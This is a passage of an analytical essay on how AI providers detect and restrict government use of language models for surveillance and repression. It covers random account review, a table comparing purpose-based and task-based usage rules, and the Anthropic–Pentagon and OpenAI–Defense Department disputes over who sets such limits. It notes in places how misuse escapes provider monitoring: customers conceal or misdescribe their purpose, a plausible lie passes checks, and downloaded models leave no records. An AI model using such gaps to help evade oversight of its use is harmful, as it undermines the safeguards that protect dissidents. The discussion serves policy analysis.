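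Building a system this way also changes who can find out about it. Outsiders could learn about earlier systems from the training manuals Amesys left in Tripoli and the requests to contractors that ICE published. A ministry whose consultant works with a language model may not publish a tender or meet a salesperson. The provider's records could then be the best evidence outside the government, but no provider would have records if the consultant used a downloaded model.

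These cases don't show how often providers recognise a repressive purpose. According to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, Anthropic said its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. If ten more governments copied the Malian system, the next report might omit them because their projects would no longer be novel. Users who explain their purpose are also easier to catch than those who don't. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls the report the company's most detailed account of misuse, but details of selected cases don't show how many others there were.

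A provider could estimate how many accounts serve repression by reviewing accounts at random. Suppose its normal monitoring has flagged 100 such accounts. Staff then review a random 1% of all accounts and find five that serve repression, one of which monitoring had already flagged. The best estimate would be about 500 such accounts in total, with monitoring catching a fifth of them. Because the sample contains only five cases, the true total could plausibly be from about 160 to 1,170. The reviewers would also have to recognise repression when they saw it. Reading the conversations of randomly chosen customers is itself a kind of surveillance, and many customers would reasonably object to it.

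### Banning a purpose or banning a task

A provider that finds a suspicious account needs a rule for judging it. Some rules ban a purpose, such as "politically-motivated" surveillance in Anthropic's audit measure. Hootsuite's ban on law enforcement use is similar. Other rules ban what a system does, whatever the reason. The European ban on social scoring is closer to this kind.

The table shows how two invented rules apply to the same four requests. The purpose rule forbids using the model to punish or deter peaceful dissent, and the task rule forbids using it to identify people who write critical posts.

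| Request | Purpose rule | Task rule |
|---|---|---|
| An airline wants to match complaints to bookings | Allows it | Forbids it, unless the rule exempts customer service |
| Police want the names of people who insulted a minister | Forbids it, if the provider learns why they want them | Forbids it |
| Police want to trace the writer of a death threat | Allows it | Allows it, if a threat doesn't count as criticism |
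| A contractor wants to speed up a database of a ministry's critics | Forbids it, if the model or provider sees what the database is for | Allows it, because the request identifies nobody |

A rule against repressive purposes gives the provider grounds to act on uses that nobody thought of when writing it, but the provider must discover the customer's motive, which the customer can conceal or misdescribe. A rule against specific tasks is easier for software to enforce, because it depends on what the customer asks for. But someone has to predict the dangerous tasks in advance, and the rule will block honest customers who need the same thing.

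A provider could use the task to decide when to ask questions and the purpose to decide what happens next. A customer who wanted to link posts about a public body to real names would have to explain why and accept some checks. Most customers would never trigger the rule. Export licensing works in a similar way and has the same weakness, since a plausible lie may be enough to get approval.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

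In early 2026, Anthropic and the US government argued publicly over who should set such limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over how the military operates, as Hall recounts.

Hall also quotes Amodei as saying "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". A practical argument for suppliers setting their own limits is that American law allows a good deal of surveillance. Immigration agencies, for example, have bought phone location data gathered by ordinary apps, so a rule that allowed every lawful use might let a model analyse such data for millions of people. The argument on Hegseth's side is that the government should have this authority, because voters can remove it but can't remove a company's executives. A military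 that depends on a supplier's approval also can't be sure its tools will work when it needs them.

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to provide the same department with models for classified work. According to Hussain and Vincent, this agreement too prohibits mass domestic surveillance and autonomous targeting. OpenAI plans to enforce these prohibitions through the contract and by keeping its models in the cloud, where it can in principle maintain its own safeguards. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he would go to jail before following an unconstitutional order. The department accepted a limit on domestic surveillance in this contract, which suggests that its disagreement with Anthropic was at least partly about how to word such a limit and who would interpret it.

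An agency and a supplier could both sign a ban on "mass domestic surveillance" in good faith and disagree about what it covers. Homeland Security, for example, denies conducting mass surveillance, although ICE's work statement asked contractors to track references to ICE across several social media platforms. In an ordinary contract, journalists or employees might notice such a disagreement and make it public, as they did with Hootsuite, but they have far less chance to do so when the work is classified.
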